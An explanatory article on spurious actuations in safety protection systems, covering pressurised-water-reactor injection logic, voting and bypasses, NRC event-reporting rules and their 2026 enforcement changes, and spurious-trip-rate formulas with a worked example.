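# Spurious safety actuations and mode-dependent interlocks, in plants and in learned controllers

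## Protection systems, operating modes and two kinds of error

A protection system measures the condition of a plant and starts a protective action when a measurement reaches a limit. Nuclear reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and cars all have them. The action may be a shutdown, a closed valve, sudden braking or, in a reactor, the injection of cold water into the cooling circuit. Protection systems sometimes act when nothing is wrong, which can itself do harm, so engineers try to prevent unneeded actuations without making the system less ready for a real emergency. One of their main tools is the interlock, which is logic that allows, forces or blocks an action according to measured conditions. Interlocks can switch protective functions on and off when a plant changes operating mode, for example from full power to refuelling.

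Software engineers now put similar monitors around controllers that learn from data and around language models that operate tools. These monitors also sometimes intervene unnecessarily. Plant practice may help engineers decide when the monitors should be active, but this idea is still being tested, and judging it requires some knowledge of how plant protection works. The American pressurised water reactor is a convenient example because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, has published the reactor's protection logic down to the individual relay.

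### From a pressure sensor to a running pump

A pressurised water reactor keeps its cooling water liquid at roughly 300 °C by holding it under high pressure. The pressuriser, a vessel attached to the cooling circuit and partly filled with steam, maintains that pressure. In the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text with pages dated 2000 and 2001, the example plant runs at 2235 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure (psig), or about 154 bar. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks, water escapes and the pressure falls. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which overheats without water around it. The plant therefore has pumps that force water back into the circuit, with boron dissolved in it to absorb neutrons. This emergency core cooling is an engineered safety feature (ESF), a system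 that limits the consequences of an accident.

The chain that starts those pumps begins with three transmitters that measure pressuriser pressure. Each has its own electronics and power supply, and designers keep the wiring and cabinets apart so that one local fault cannot disable two transmitters. A transmitter and its electronics make up a channel. Within each channel, the signal reaches a bistable, an electronic switch with an adjustable threshold called the setpoint, which is 1807 psig for emergency injection. The bistable holds a voltage on its output while the pressure is above the setpoint, and the voltage drops to zero when the pressure falls to the setpoint.

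Safety analysts first calculate an analytical limit, the pressure at which action must start to keep the accident within acceptable bounds, and then place the setpoint on the safe side of it. According to NRC's *Engineered Safety Feature Actuation System (ESFAS) Instrumentation* (2004), the margin has to cover calibration error, imperfect repeatability, drift between tests and the errors added by a harsh accident environment. For a low-pressure function, the safe side is above the limit, closer to normal operating pressure. Each allowance for instrument error therefore moves the setpoint closer to pressures that a healthy plant may reach in an ordinary disturbance.

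The three yes-or-no signals go to two identical sets of logic, trains A and B, in separate cabinets. Each train starts injection when at least two of the three channels signal for it. Engineers call this 2-out-of-3 or 2oo3 voting, and use K-out-of-N (KooN) for the general case. Either train can protect the plant alone. After a successful vote, the train energises master relays, each of which switches on one to four slave relays. Each slave relay serves up to four pieces of equipment, such as pump starters and valves.

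The signal then triggers several actions at once. The reactor shuts down, unless a separate low-pressure trip at 1865 psig has already shut it down. Three sets of pumps drive borated water from a storage tank into the pipes that lead to the reactor vessel. Valves close off the non-essential pipes through the containment, the strong building around the reactor. Normal feedwater to the steam generators stops and an auxiliary supply takes over. The emergency diesel generators start even if the grid is healthy. A memory circuit keeps the signal on even if the pressure recovers, and for about a minute the operators cannot cancel it, even if the injection was a mistake. According to the NRC, this lockout stops anyone from interrupting a genuine actuation and gives slow equipment time to reach its proper position.

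The chain is complete only when the water can flow, so NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, the model for the operating rules in plant licences, defines ESF response time as the time from when the measured quantity passes its setpoint at the sensor until the equipment can perform its function. This includes the time for valves to reach their positions and pumps to reach pressure, and any delay in starting the diesels.

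An actuation is the start of a protective action, whatever the cause. A demand is a real condition in which the action is needed. The relays respond to low pressure on two channels. The designers inferred a broken pipe from low pressure, and that inference holds only in the plant conditions they assumed.

### Two errors, and what fail-safe design does to them

A protection system can fail to act when there is a demand (a false negative) or act when there is none (a false positive). Engineers measure false negatives by the probability of failure on demand (PFD). They use the spurious trip rate (STR) to count only the false positives caused by faults, false signals and human slips.

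Risk studies that NRC cites show how serious the first error can be. If the reactor protection system were certain to fail, the expected frequency of core damage would be 1300 times greater at the Surry plant in Virginia and 450 times greater at Sequoyah in Tennessee. These figures explain why designers lean towards having the system act, though they cover the whole protection system, including reactor trip, and so don't measure the effect of injection alone.

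Fail-safe design builds that preference into the hardware. A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when its parts fail in the ways they are most likely to, and for protection electronics the most likely failure is a loss of power. In the trip circuit, voltage holds the breakers closed, and the breakers carry the current that holds the control rods out of the core. If the voltage is lost, the breakers open and the rods drop. NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training text on plants by another American maker, Combustion Engineering, calls this arrangement "de-energize to actuate".

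If a circuit needs voltage to trip the reactor, a cut wire can go unnoticed until a trip is needed, and then the trip fails. In a fail-safe circuit, the same cut immediately produces a shutdown signal. The wire is just as likely to break, but the break is now a cause of spurious trips rather than of failures to trip when needed.

Voting recovers part of this loss, as NRC explains by adding one channel at a time. With a single channel, a transmitter stuck at a healthy reading leaves the reactor unprotected. With two channels, either of which can trip the reactor (1oo2), the second still provides protection if the first is stuck, but a false unsafe reading in either channel shuts down a healthy plant. With three channels, two of which must agree to trip the reactor (2oo3), a single failure can neither cause a trip nor prevent one.

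That holds until somebody tests a channel. Technicians put the channel under test into its tripped state, which leaves the other two in a 1oo2 arrangement, so one more false signal completes the vote. With a fourth channel, they can instead bypass the one under test and keep a 2oo3 vote among the rest. Failures also change the vote. NRC notes that in the three-channel case, a channel that has failed without tripping leaves a 2oo2 vote, and one that has failed in the tripped state leaves 1oo2. The 2oo2 vote makes a missed demand more likely, and the 1oo2 vote makes an unneeded actuation more likely.

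Emergency injection only partly follows the fail-safe rule. The bistables call for injection by dropping their voltage, so a channel that loses power counts as a vote for injection. The master and slave relays need voltage to start anything, so a train that loses power at its output leaves its pumps idle. This difference is probably deliberate. Control rods have one safe direction, into the core, whereas pumping cold water into a healthy circuit is not clearly the safe choice, and the pumps need electricity in any case. The federal design criterion allows for the difference. According to the NRC, it requires a protection system that loses power to go to a safe state or to one that its designers have shown to be acceptable. If one train fails to inject when needed, the second train, which has its own diesel generator, does so instead.

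### Operating modes

A reactor is sometimes shut down, cold or open, and a measurement that indicates a demand in one state may not indicate one in another. The regulator, the NRC, defines six operating modes for a Westinghouse plant with fuel in the vessel, based on the state of the chain reaction, the power level, the average coolant temperature and the tension of the bolts that hold down the vessel head. The table gives the state of the chain reaction as k-effective, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the previous one, where 1 means that the reaction just sustains itself. The temperature limits are typical values that a plant may replace with its own. The last column gives the usual pressure in each mode, which is not part of the definition.

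| Mode | Chain reaction and power | Average coolant temperature | Vessel and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Power operation | k-effective at least 0.99; above 5% power | Hot (no limit in the definition) | Closed, full pressure |
| 2 Startup | k-effective at least 0.99; 5% power or less | Hot (no limit in the definition) | Closed, at or near full pressure |
| 3 Hot standby | k-effective below 0.99 | 350 °F (177 °C) or more | Closed, full pressure or on the way down or up |
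| 4 Hot shutdown | k-effective below 0.99 | Between 200 and 350 °F (93 to 177 °C) | Closed, well below full pressure |
| 5 Cold shutdown | k-effective below 0.99 | 200 °F (93 °C) or less | Head bolted down, little or no pressure |
| 6 Refuelling | No limit in the definition | Cold in practice | One or more head bolts slack, or head off |

At full power, a pressure of 1807 psig is 428 psi below normal, and the NRC treats it as a sign of a loss-of-coolant accident. In cold shutdown, a far lower pressure is normal because the operators have reduced it on purpose, and all three transmitters measure it correctly. If the injection function stayed enabled while they reduced the pressure, the emergency pumps would start every time the plant shut down for refuelling.

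An interlock deals with this. When two of the three channels show less than 1915 psig, the logic allows the operators to manually block the low-pressure injection signal, which they must do before the pressure falls another 108 psi. The pressure condition is a permissive, a condition that must hold before anyone may block or enable a protective function. The planned block is an operating bypass. When the pressure rises back above 1915 psig, the logic removes the block automatically. According to the NRC, some protection signals are not required for safety during controlled changes of plant state, and blocking them prevents inadvertent trips and ESF actuations.

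"Bypass" has a second meaning in the same control rooms. NRC's *Reactor Protective System (RPS) Instrumentation*, which covers reactor trips at Combustion Engineering plants, distinguishes an operating bypass from a trip channel bypass. In a trip channel bypass, a technician takes one channel out of the vote for repair or testing while the other channels keep protecting the plant. An operating bypass removes a function from every channel at once because the plant does not need that function in its current state.

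The permissive and the mode also differ, although people often speak as if one followed from the other. Temperature separates hot standby from hot shutdown, while the injection block depends on pressure, and a plant in hot standby may be above or below 1915 psig. The logic uses a few pressures and temperatures that usually accompany "mode 3", but it has no representation of the mode itself.

While the block is in place, a real leak will not start injection by this route. Injection will still start if pressure inside the containment reaches 3.5 psig, a signal the operators cannot block, and they can always start the pumps by hand. In the EPR, a later European design, automatic injection is available in every mode, according to the *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*. The measurement that triggers it depends on the state of the plant: pressuriser pressure, the margin to boiling in the pipe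 that carries hot water out of the reactor, or the water level in that pipe. This closes much of the gap in protection but requires more instruments and logic to select the right one.

### Three cases behind one signal

Suppose that the low-pressure vote succeeds and the pumps start. At least three different things may have happened.

An injection signal may be false, as when the plant is at full power and normal pressure, but one channel is tripped for a test and a second transmitter fails low. It may also be true in a mode where injection is not needed, as when the plant is cooling down, every instrument is reading correctly, and nobody has blocked the signal. If a pipe has broken at full power, the signal is true and injection is needed.

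These cases look the same inside the logic cabinets, with two or more bistables at zero volts, but they need different remedies. Better transmitters and stricter voting reduce false signals. They do not prevent injection during an unblocked cooldown, because the transmitters are already accurate and a fourth accurate one would also vote for injection. Distinguishing the cooldown from a broken pipe requires information about the state of the plant, which an operating bypass supplies. The bypass cannot help with a false signal at full power, because the protective function must stay active then.

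"Unneeded actuation" covers both actuations caused by a false signal and those that occur when operators cool the plant down without blocking the safety system. "Spurious actuation" is narrower and applies only to those caused by a fault, a false signal or a human slip. An actuation during cooldown is therefore spurious if an operator forgot the block switches, even though the pressure reading was correct. The same actuation would be valid under the regulator's legal test, because real plant conditions met the initiation requirements.

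## How unneeded actuations are classified and reported

When a safety system starts at an American reactor, two sections of the federal regulations determine whether the licensee (the company that holds the operating licence) must report it to the NRC. 10 CFR 50.72 requires a telephone call within hours of certain events. 10 CFR 50.73 requires a report within 60 days, normally a written licensee event report. The 60-day rule is more useful for counting unneeded actuations because it covers false signals as well as true ones.

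The paragraph on actuations, 50.73(a)(2)(iv), takes up less than a page in eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, the government's online text of the regulation as of July 2026. It is harder to apply, and NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* (NUREG-1022, Revision 3), a 2013 staff document, has eight pages of definitions and worked examples on actuations alone. The guidelines are not law, but they describe what the staff accepts as compliance.

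### From an actuation to a report

The licensee first checks whether the system is on the regulation's list of nine groups, which starts with the reactor protection system. The list covers emergency core cooling separately for the two American reactor types, pressurised water reactors and boiling water reactors, the latter being those in which the water boils inside the reactor vessel. It also includes auxiliary feedwater, the sprays and fan coolers that cool the containment, the emergency diesel generators, the emergency service water that carries heat out of the plant, and a few cooling systems found only in boiling water reactors. Signals that close containment valves count only if they affect more than one system, or several of the main steam isolation valves, which shut the pipes to the turbine. This paragraph of the regulation requires no report for a system that is not on the list.

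The NRC staff interpret the list as covering systems and trains rather than single components. One valve or pump usually cannot limit an accident alone, so licensees usually do not report its actuation. In one NRC example, an operator testing the main steam isolation valves closed valve D when the procedure specified valve C. The licensee does not have to report this spurious actuation. The list does cover a single diesel generator, because it performs the whole function of its train.

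The staff make an exception for a single component that operators start deliberately in response to a problem. At a pressurised water reactor, maintenance workers pulled an instrument line out of its fitting, causing a leak of 70 to 80 gallons a minute. The control room operators started a second charging pump by hand to restore the water level and decided the plant needed neither a reactor trip nor emergency injection. The licensee had to report the pump start, even though it involved only one component, because the operators had used the pump to respond to a real leak.

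The NRC counts a multichannel system as actuated only when enough channels have responded to complete the minimum logic. Emergency injection starts on a 2oo3 vote, so one channel at zero volts is not a reportable actuation. A transmitter could fail low every few months and never appear in a report under this paragraph, even though after each failure one more false signal would start an injection. The licensee must still report if plant conditions should have started the system and only one channel responded, because protection has then failed. Completing the logic counts as an actuation even if the equipment then fails to do its job. In another example, a diesel started but supplied no power because its breaker did not close, and the event was still reportable.

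The licensee then has to decide whether the actuation was pre-planned, meaning that the control room expected it at a particular step of a procedure. Pre-planned actuations are exempt from reporting. In an ordinary shutdown, for example, the operators may reduce power to a low level and then trip the reactor by hand to insert the rods. The licensee does not have to report that trip, but must report a trip forced by something unexpected earlier in the same shutdown.

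Two of the examples show how narrow this exception is. At a boiling water reactor, a breaker problem stopped both of the pumps that circulate water through the core. Power can oscillate when this happens, so the operators tripped the reactor, as a written procedure required. The licensee notified NRC, then withdrew the notification because it believed the event was not reportable. After discussion with NRC staff, it agreed that the event was reportable because, although the operators had followed a procedure, the loss of the pumps had forced them to do so. In the other case, technicians fitted a jumper, a temporary electrical connection, to prevent unwanted actuations during maintenance. The work request warned that the jumper might well lose contact, and the operators were told this before work began. It did lose contact, which closed several containment valves and started a gas treatment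 system. This event was also reportable because the actuations were not a planned part of the work, even though the operators knew they might happen.

How a licensee reports an unplanned actuation of a listed system depends on whether the actuation was valid. An actuation is valid if real plant conditions met the requirements for starting the system, or if an operator started it on purpose. Any other actuation is invalid. The licensee must submit a written report of a valid actuation within 60 days.

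An invalid actuation needs no report if the system was already properly out of service or had already completed its function, as when a reactor trip signal arrives with the rods already in the core. A system is properly out of service only if the plant's staff met every procedural requirement for removing it, including the clearance documents, the tags on the equipment and control boards, and the positions of valves and breakers. The licensee must report all other invalid actuations within 60 days, either in writing or by telephone. If an actuation exposes a defect that would have stopped the system from working, other paragraphs of the rules still require a report.

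The telephone option does not apply to a trip of a critical reactor, one whose chain reaction is sustaining itself. The licensee must call the NRC within four hours and follow with a written report, even if the signal was false. This is probably because a trip from power stops the turbine, upsets the feedwater and leaves the operators with decay heat to remove, whether or not the signal was correct.

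The table gives the result for an unplanned actuation of a listed system with its minimum logic complete.

| What happened | Immediate call under 50.72 | Report within 60 days under 50.73 |
|---|---|---|
| Trip of a critical reactor, valid or invalid | Within 4 hours | Written |
| Emergency injection into the reactor on a valid signal | Within 4 hours | Written |
| Other valid actuation | Within 8 hours, except for emergency service water | Written |
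| Invalid actuation, with the system in service and its function not yet done | None | Written or by telephone |
| Invalid actuation, with the system properly out of service or its function already done | None | None |

Since February 2026, NRC has not cited licensees for missing the calls in the second and third rows.

### Valid does not mean needed

In one of NRC's examples, the operators of a boiling water reactor in hot shutdown were lining up the residual heat removal system, which cools the core after shutdown, when the water level in the vessel began to fall for unknown reasons. The low level produced a reactor trip signal and a signal to close a group of containment valves. Every control rod was already in the core, and the operators had already closed those valves by hand, so neither signal had any effect. NRC still classes both as valid, because a sensor had measured a real water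 level at its setpoint, and it requires a telephone call and a written report. The exception for a function already completed does not apply here because it covers only invalid actuations.

The regulator has good reason to want that report, because water was leaving the vessel and nobody knew why. The operators stopped the loss by isolating the heat removal system. Neither automatic action could help, because the rods were in and the valves were shut.

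In a second example, a false signal actuated the reactor protection system at a boiling water reactor that had no fuel in it. Nothing moved, because the staff had properly taken the control rod drives out of service. NRC says the event is not reportable because the signal was invalid and the system was out of service. It does not cite the empty core as a reason. Under 50.73, licensees report events regardless of the plant's mode or power level, so refuelling alone does not exempt an actuation. The mode matters only indirectly, because it affects which systems the staff have taken out of service.

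The third example is less clear-cut. During a calibration, a technician accidentally caused a short circuit that cut power to an essential bus, one of the electrical supplies for safety equipment. A diesel generator started, as it should. The actuation was valid because the bus had actually lost power, and it was reportable because the calibration procedure did not say that the diesel would start at that step.

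The diesel was needed in the narrow sense that the bus had lost its supply. But there had been no accident or grid failure, and the diesel would have had nothing to do without the technician's slip. The legal test considers only the state of the bus, not what caused it, so the start signal was valid. If the technician had instead shorted the voltage-sensing wiring during the same calibration, and the bus had stayed live, the diesel would have started on an invalid signal.

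An intentional manual actuation is valid by definition unless it is part of a planned test. If an operator misreads a gauge and starts injection into a healthy reactor, the actuation is therefore valid even though it was unneeded.

An invalid actuation is almost always unneeded, since no real plant condition called for it. A valid actuation may also be unneeded, so counting only invalid actuations underestimates the number of unneeded ones. The undercount is greatest during shutdown and mode changes, when true measurements most often have a harmless cause, as in an unblocked cooldown.

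The written reports contain enough detail to correct for this. Under 50.73, the licensee must describe the operating conditions before the event, the cause of each failure or human error if known, the responses of the safety systems, and similar earlier events at the plant, so a reader can judge whether there was a demand. The telephone alternative provides much less. NRC requests the trains and systems that actuated, whether each actuation was complete or partial, and whether the system started and worked. These items help estimate how reliably a pump starts, but they don't include the cause of the actuation. The telephone option applies only to invalid actuations, and an engineer trying to prevent another one needs to know the cause most of all.

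### Why the regulator wants reports of needless starts

The NRC bases the rule on the premise that safety systems exist to limit the consequences of significant events, so they should work properly when called upon and should not be challenged frequently or unnecessarily. The agency therefore wants to know both when a system was needed, whether or not it worked, and when one started unnecessarily.

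In 1983, partly in response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, NRC revised its rule on telephone reports and put its requirements for written reports into a new section, 50.73. Both changes took effect on 1 January 1984. The original paragraph on actuations covered every engineered safety feature, including the reactor protection system, and exempted only pre-planned actuations. Licensees had 30 days to submit a written report. The industry complained of nuisance reporting because many plants classed ventilation dampers and similar equipment as engineered safety features, so a brief false reading on a radiation monitor could require the same paperwork as a real injection.

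In September 1992, the NRC partly conceded the point and exempted some invalid actuations from reporting. The exemptions covered actuations that occurred while the system was properly out of service or after its function was complete, and those that involved only certain ventilation systems or the system that purifies the reactor water. Other invalid actuations stayed reportable.

A larger revision followed in October 2000 and took effect in January 2001. NRC replaced the open category of engineered safety features with a named list, so plants no longer classified the same equipment differently. It extended the deadline for written reports from 30 days to 60, dropped immediate calls for invalid actuations other than trips of a critical reactor, and introduced the telephone option. It declined to drop invalid actuations from the 60-day rule because it wanted the data to estimate the equipment's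 reliability. The telephone report therefore covers little beyond which trains started and whether they worked. That was reasonable for a regulator interested mainly in failures to start, but it makes the reports a poor source for studying why protection starts without need.

The 2013 guidelines changed no requirements, but they illustrate the scope of the 2000 list with an example about reactor water purification. Valves on that system's suction line closed on a pressure signal, a response designed to isolate a broken pipe. NRC classes the signal as valid but requires no report, because it affected valves in only one system. Validity alone therefore does not determine whether a plant must report an actuation, and the failed-jumper actuation was reportable even though it was invalid.

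### The missed calls that NRC stopped citing

In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned for an end to all immediate notices of non-emergency events. The NRC agreed to examine whether the notices were an unnecessary burden and whether it could reduce them without losing a comparable safety benefit. A licensee that declares an emergency would still have to call at once.

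The reporting burden is hard to judge from the published figures. According to PRIA's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual*, NRC estimates 563 responses and 281.5 hours a year, or half an hour each, for the voluntary worksheets that licensees use when they telephone. Most of the work for a call due within four hours is presumably finding out what happened while the plant is still recovering, rather than filling in the worksheet.

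In July 2021 the Commission, the appointed panel that heads the NRC, told the staff to go ahead with a rule. The staff were not to shift the work of gathering information onto resident inspectors, and they were to stop if the costs outweighed the benefits or if the agency would lose too much awareness of events at plants. In November 2022 the staff recommended keeping five of the non-emergency notices, eliminating six and revising the guidance on two more. The proposal they sent to the Commission in June 2024 would have removed the call to report emergency injection on a valid signal. *50.72 Proposed Rule*, a set of NRC slides on the proposal, also marks the call to report other system actuations for elimination, but leaves the call to report reactor trips unchanged.

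NRC stopped enforcing most of these requirements before it changed the rule. In *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002*, Pham (2026) announced on 10 February 2026 that the agency would not cite licensees for past or future violations of five notification requirements. Two are the four-hour call for emergency injection on a valid signal and the eight-hour call for valid actuation of other listed systems. The other three concern conditions that could have prevented a safety function, the transport of a contaminated person to hospital, and events that lead to a news release or a notice to another government agency. The memorandum covers five of the six notices that the slides mark for elimination, leaving out the one on lost emergency preparedness capabilities. It also leaves out trips of a critical reactor, so those calls remain enforceable.

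Pham gives cost as the main reason. While preparing the analysis for the proposed rule, the staff found that eliminating certain notices would save the industry and the NRC money without affecting the agency's mission or safety. The memorandum also refers to executive orders to reduce the regulatory burden on energy producers.

The memorandum applies only to 50.72. Licensees must still file 60-day reports under 50.73, both for valid actuations and for the invalid ones that the rule covers, so the long-run record of actuations should not change. NRC may, however, lose prompt knowledge of actuations. Its staff wrote in the guidelines that injection into the reactor is generally more serious than an actuation without injection, and gave this as the reason for a four-hour deadline instead of eight. A real loss-of-coolant accident would normally lead the licensee to declare an emergency, which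 it would still have to report by telephone. The calls most likely to lapse are those about valid actuations without an emergency, such as the falling water level in hot shutdown and the diesel started by a short circuit. NRC may now learn of such events as late as two months afterward.

The memorandum runs until 23 November 2026, or until NRC publishes new rules that eliminate the notices, whichever comes first. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) lists the same day as the planned publication date of the final rule, which suggests that NRC meant the memorandum to cover the period until then. By the time that document appeared, NRC had merged the notification rule into a broader one on reactor licensing, decommissioning and operational oversight, as part of its response to Executive Order 14300 on reforming the agency.

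NRC had planned to publish the merged proposal on 7 May 2026, but the proposal did not reach the White House office that reviews draft regulations until 17 July and was still there 46 days later (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *OIRA Tracker Fact Sheet*, 2026). On 11 September NRC announced a broad overhaul of its rules on reactor licensing and oversight (Goldberg, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, 2026). According to Hale (*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026), it covers existing plants as well as new applicants. The overhaul is probably the merged rule, though NRC's list includes another rule with a similar title, on licensing, safety oversight and siting.

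In either case it was a proposal, four months behind the date planned for the merged rule. NRC still had to take comments and write a final version. In early October 2026 the notification requirements remained in the regulations, and NRC was still not citing licensees for failing to meet them. If no final rule appears by 23 November and NRC does not extend the memorandum, licensees will again face citations for missed calls.

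### How chemical plants and the international scale treat the same event

Refineries and chemical plants in the United States use a voluntary standard, the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754, which sorts process safety events into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover releases of material, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems that did not lead to such a release, and Tier 4 covers signs of how well a site maintains its safeguards. Companies use the Tier 3 figures mainly internally, so there is no public file of event narratives like the NRC's.

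An activation of a safety instrumented system, the process industry's name for an automatic protection system, belongs in Tier 3 when a process variable outside its acceptable range triggered it. Tests and planned shutdowns do not count. This criterion is close to NRC's idea of a valid signal and has the same weakness, since a true high pressure counts even if the operating mode made it harmless. The two differ in how they treat false signals. A shutdown caused by a failed transmitter is not a Tier 3 challenge, because the process stayed within its range, and engineers record such events separately as spurious trips. A rising Tier 3 count therefore suggests that the process keeps reaching its limits, but it cannot be used to detect bad sensors in the protection system.

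The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is used to tell the public how serious an event was. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, with level 0 for deviations without safety significance. For an event that caused no harm or release, the rating depends on defence in depth, which is judged by how likely the triggering event was and how much of the protection remained available. A false signal that starts a safety system ordinarily rates level 0 if the plant then returns to normal operation without trouble. A rare and genuine triggering event can rate higher even if every safety system worked.

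If a false signal starts emergency injection at full power and trips the reactor, the American licensee must report it by telephone within four hours, because the reactor was critical, and then send a written report. The event would normally rate level 0 on INES if the plant recovered as designed. A chemical plant that shut down because of a similar instrument fault would not add to its Tier 3 count.

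## Why protection trips without need and how the rate is calculated

Engineers can count unneeded actuations from event reports after they happen, but a designer has to estimate their frequency beforehand. Most published methods for doing so come from the oil, gas and chemical industries, where engineers call each protective task of a safety instrumented system a safety instrumented function. Each function has sensors, a logic solver that takes the vote, and final elements, usually valves.

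*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a pipeline rated for 139 bar that continues into a section rated for only 48 bar. Three transmitters measure the pressure. When at least two of them show 48 bar (2oo3 voting), the logic solver closes two shutdown valves in series. Closing either valve stops the flow, so the valve arrangement is 1oo2.

### One element, one function, the whole process

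Plant staff use "spurious trip" for several different events. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguished three of them. A spurious operation occurs when a single element activates without a demand, as when one transmitter shows 50 bar in a pipe at 40 bar. A spurious trip occurs when enough elements activate to carry out the whole function. A spurious shutdown stops all or part of the process without a demand.

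The effect of a single fault depends on where it occurs. In Ye's pipeline, a transmitter that reads high causes only a spurious operation, because the other two outvote it. A valve that closes by itself blocks the pipe, so this spurious operation is also a trip and a shutdown. A spurious trip does not always stop the process. Rausand and Lundteigen (2017), in *Solutions for problems*, describe a function that only warns the operators of high pressure. The operators may then decide to keep the process running. A process can also stop without any action by the protection system, because a pump or compressor breaks down.

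These distinctions matter when failure rates come from plant records. Shutdown records omit the many faulty transmitters that the voting logic kept from causing a trip, while counting every faulty transmitter greatly overstates the number of trips. The NRC likewise distinguishes one channel from the whole function by requiring the minimum logic to be complete for an actuation.

### What sets off a trip

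The simplest cause of a spurious trip is a component failure that produces the protective action, such as a transmitter that drifts high or a valve that closes because hydraulic fluid leaks from its actuator. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic protection systems, classes these as safe failures because they put the equipment into its safe state or make that more likely. OREDA, a reliability database for the offshore industry, classes the same failures as critical because they interrupt production.

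Loss of a shared supply can activate many elements at once. A fail-safe shutdown valve needs current, air or hydraulic pressure to stay open, so when a supply fails, every such valve on it closes. Rausand and Lundteigen describe an exception, the blowout preventer, which sits on top of an oil or gas well and can cut through whatever is in the well and seal it. If it acted on an accidental loss of power, it might cut through drilling tools when the crew had better options, such as pumping in heavier mud. Engineers therefore sometimes design it to need power to act, and accept that a power failure will not automatically make the well safe.

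A protection system may also trip the plant because it detects a fault in itself. A healthy pressure transmitter sends a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, so a current outside that range indicates a failure. If three of the four transmitters in a 2oo4 vote fail in this way, the function can no longer respond to a demand. Rausand and Lundteigen consider it reasonable for the logic solver to then shut down the plant, since running without protection may be too risky. Although this shutdown is deliberate, it counts toward the spurious trip rate because there was no demand.

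False demands come from outside the equipment. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes one fire detector set off by reflected sunlight and another set off by a welder's torch. Because the torch's flame is real, the remedy in that case is an operating bypass, as it is when protection is left unblocked during a reactor cooldown, rather than a better detector or a rule that more detectors must agree before a trip.

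Voting also fails against common causes, which affect several channels together. Technicians may calibrate all three transmitters against the same faulty gauge, or vibration may loosen the same connector in each. The channels may also share a design error in their logic. Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman, in *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation of nuclear instrumentation*, regard such errors as hard to analyse and a high risk for safety.

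Human slips matter most during tests, when one channel of a 2oo3 group is already tripped and a technician may disconnect a second by mistake.

### How voting changes both errors

Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, derives the probability of failure on demand from the time since the last proof test, a functional test that reveals hidden failures. Let D be the rate at which one channel fails dangerously without the automatic diagnostics detecting it, and T the time between tests. The probability that the channel has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−Dt), which is close to Dt when Dt is small. This probability rises from zero just after one test to DT just before the next, so its average is DT/2.

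In a 1oo2 group, protection is lost only when both channels have failed. The chance of this at time t is (Dt)², and its average over the interval is (DT)²/3. This is a third larger than the square of DT/2, because both channels' chances of having failed peak at the same time, just before the test. In a 2oo2 group, the failure of either channel disables the function, so the average is twice that of one channel, or DT. A 2oo3 group fails when any two channels have failed. Each of the three possible pairs contributes (DT)²/3, for a total of (DT)².

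To calculate the spurious trip rate, let S be the rate of spurious failures in one channel and R the time needed to repair it. A single channel trips the plant at rate S, and a 1oo2 group does so at rate 2S because either channel can cause a trip. In a 2oo2 group, one of the two channels fails at rate 2S, but the plant trips only if the other fails during the repair. The probability of that is about SR, so the trip rate is about 2S²R. In a 2oo3 group, any of the three channels can fail first and either of the remaining two can fail next, so the rate is about 3S × 2SR, or 6S²R.

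The two errors depend on different lengths of time. Dangerous failures stay hidden until the next test, which may be months away. An alarm or a trip normally reveals a spurious failure at once, so the group is exposed to a second failure only for the hours it takes to repair the first.

These results assume that channels fail independently. The usual correction defines β as the share of each channel's failures that come from a common cause and affect all channels. The formulas for independent failures then use (1 − β)D in place of D and (1 − β)S in place of S. Common-cause failures are treated like those of a single channel, and add βDT/2 to the PFD and βS to the trip rate. In a 1oo2 group, where one channel's spurious failure is enough to cause a trip, the total trip rate is 2(1 − β)S + βS, or (2 − β)S.

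Lundteigen and Rausand state the trade-off in general form. A group that acts when at least K of its N channels signal a trip avoids a spurious trip only if at least N − K + 1 channels do not signal one. It can tolerate N − K dangerous failures and K − 1 spurious ones. A 1oo3 group tolerates two dangerous failures and no spurious ones, and a 2oo4 group tolerates two dangerous and one spurious.

The formulas assume that the channels are identical and fail at constant rates, that technicians test all of them at the same time, and that each test finds every dangerous failure and leaves the channel as good as new. They also assume that the products DT and SR are much smaller than one. The trip rates above leave out false demands, trips forced by detected faults, and mistakes during testing, which a designer has to add separately.

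### A worked example

Suppose each channel has an undetected dangerous failure rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a spurious failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. β is 5% for both kinds of failure, tests are a year (8,760 hours) apart, and a repair takes 8 hours.

| Voting | PFD formula | PFD | Spurious trip rate formula | Trips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | DT/2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | S | 0.044 |
| 1oo2 | [(1 − β)DT]²/3 + βDT/2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | (2 − β)S | 0.085 |
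| 2oo2 | (2 − β)DT/2 | 8.5 × 10⁻³ | 2[(1 − β)S]²R + βS | 0.0022 |
| 2oo3 | [(1 − β)DT]² + βDT/2 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6[(1 − β)S]²R + βS | 0.0022 |

Changing from 1oo2 to 2oo3 voting cuts the spurious trip rate by a factor of 39, from one trip in about 12 years to one in about 450, and raises the PFD by only 19%. A site with fifty of these sensor groups would have about four spurious trips a year with 1oo2 and one every nine years with 2oo3. A 2oo2 group trips as rarely as a 2oo3 group because both require two votes, but without the third transmitter it is thirty times more likely to miss a demand.

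Common causes account for 99.6% of the 2oo3 trip rate, contributing 0.00219 trips a year compared with 0.0000095 from independent pairs of failures. If a designer left β out, the formula would give an implausible rate of one spurious trip in 95,000 years. Common causes also account for about three-quarters of the 2oo3 group's PFD and nine-tenths of the 1oo2 group's.

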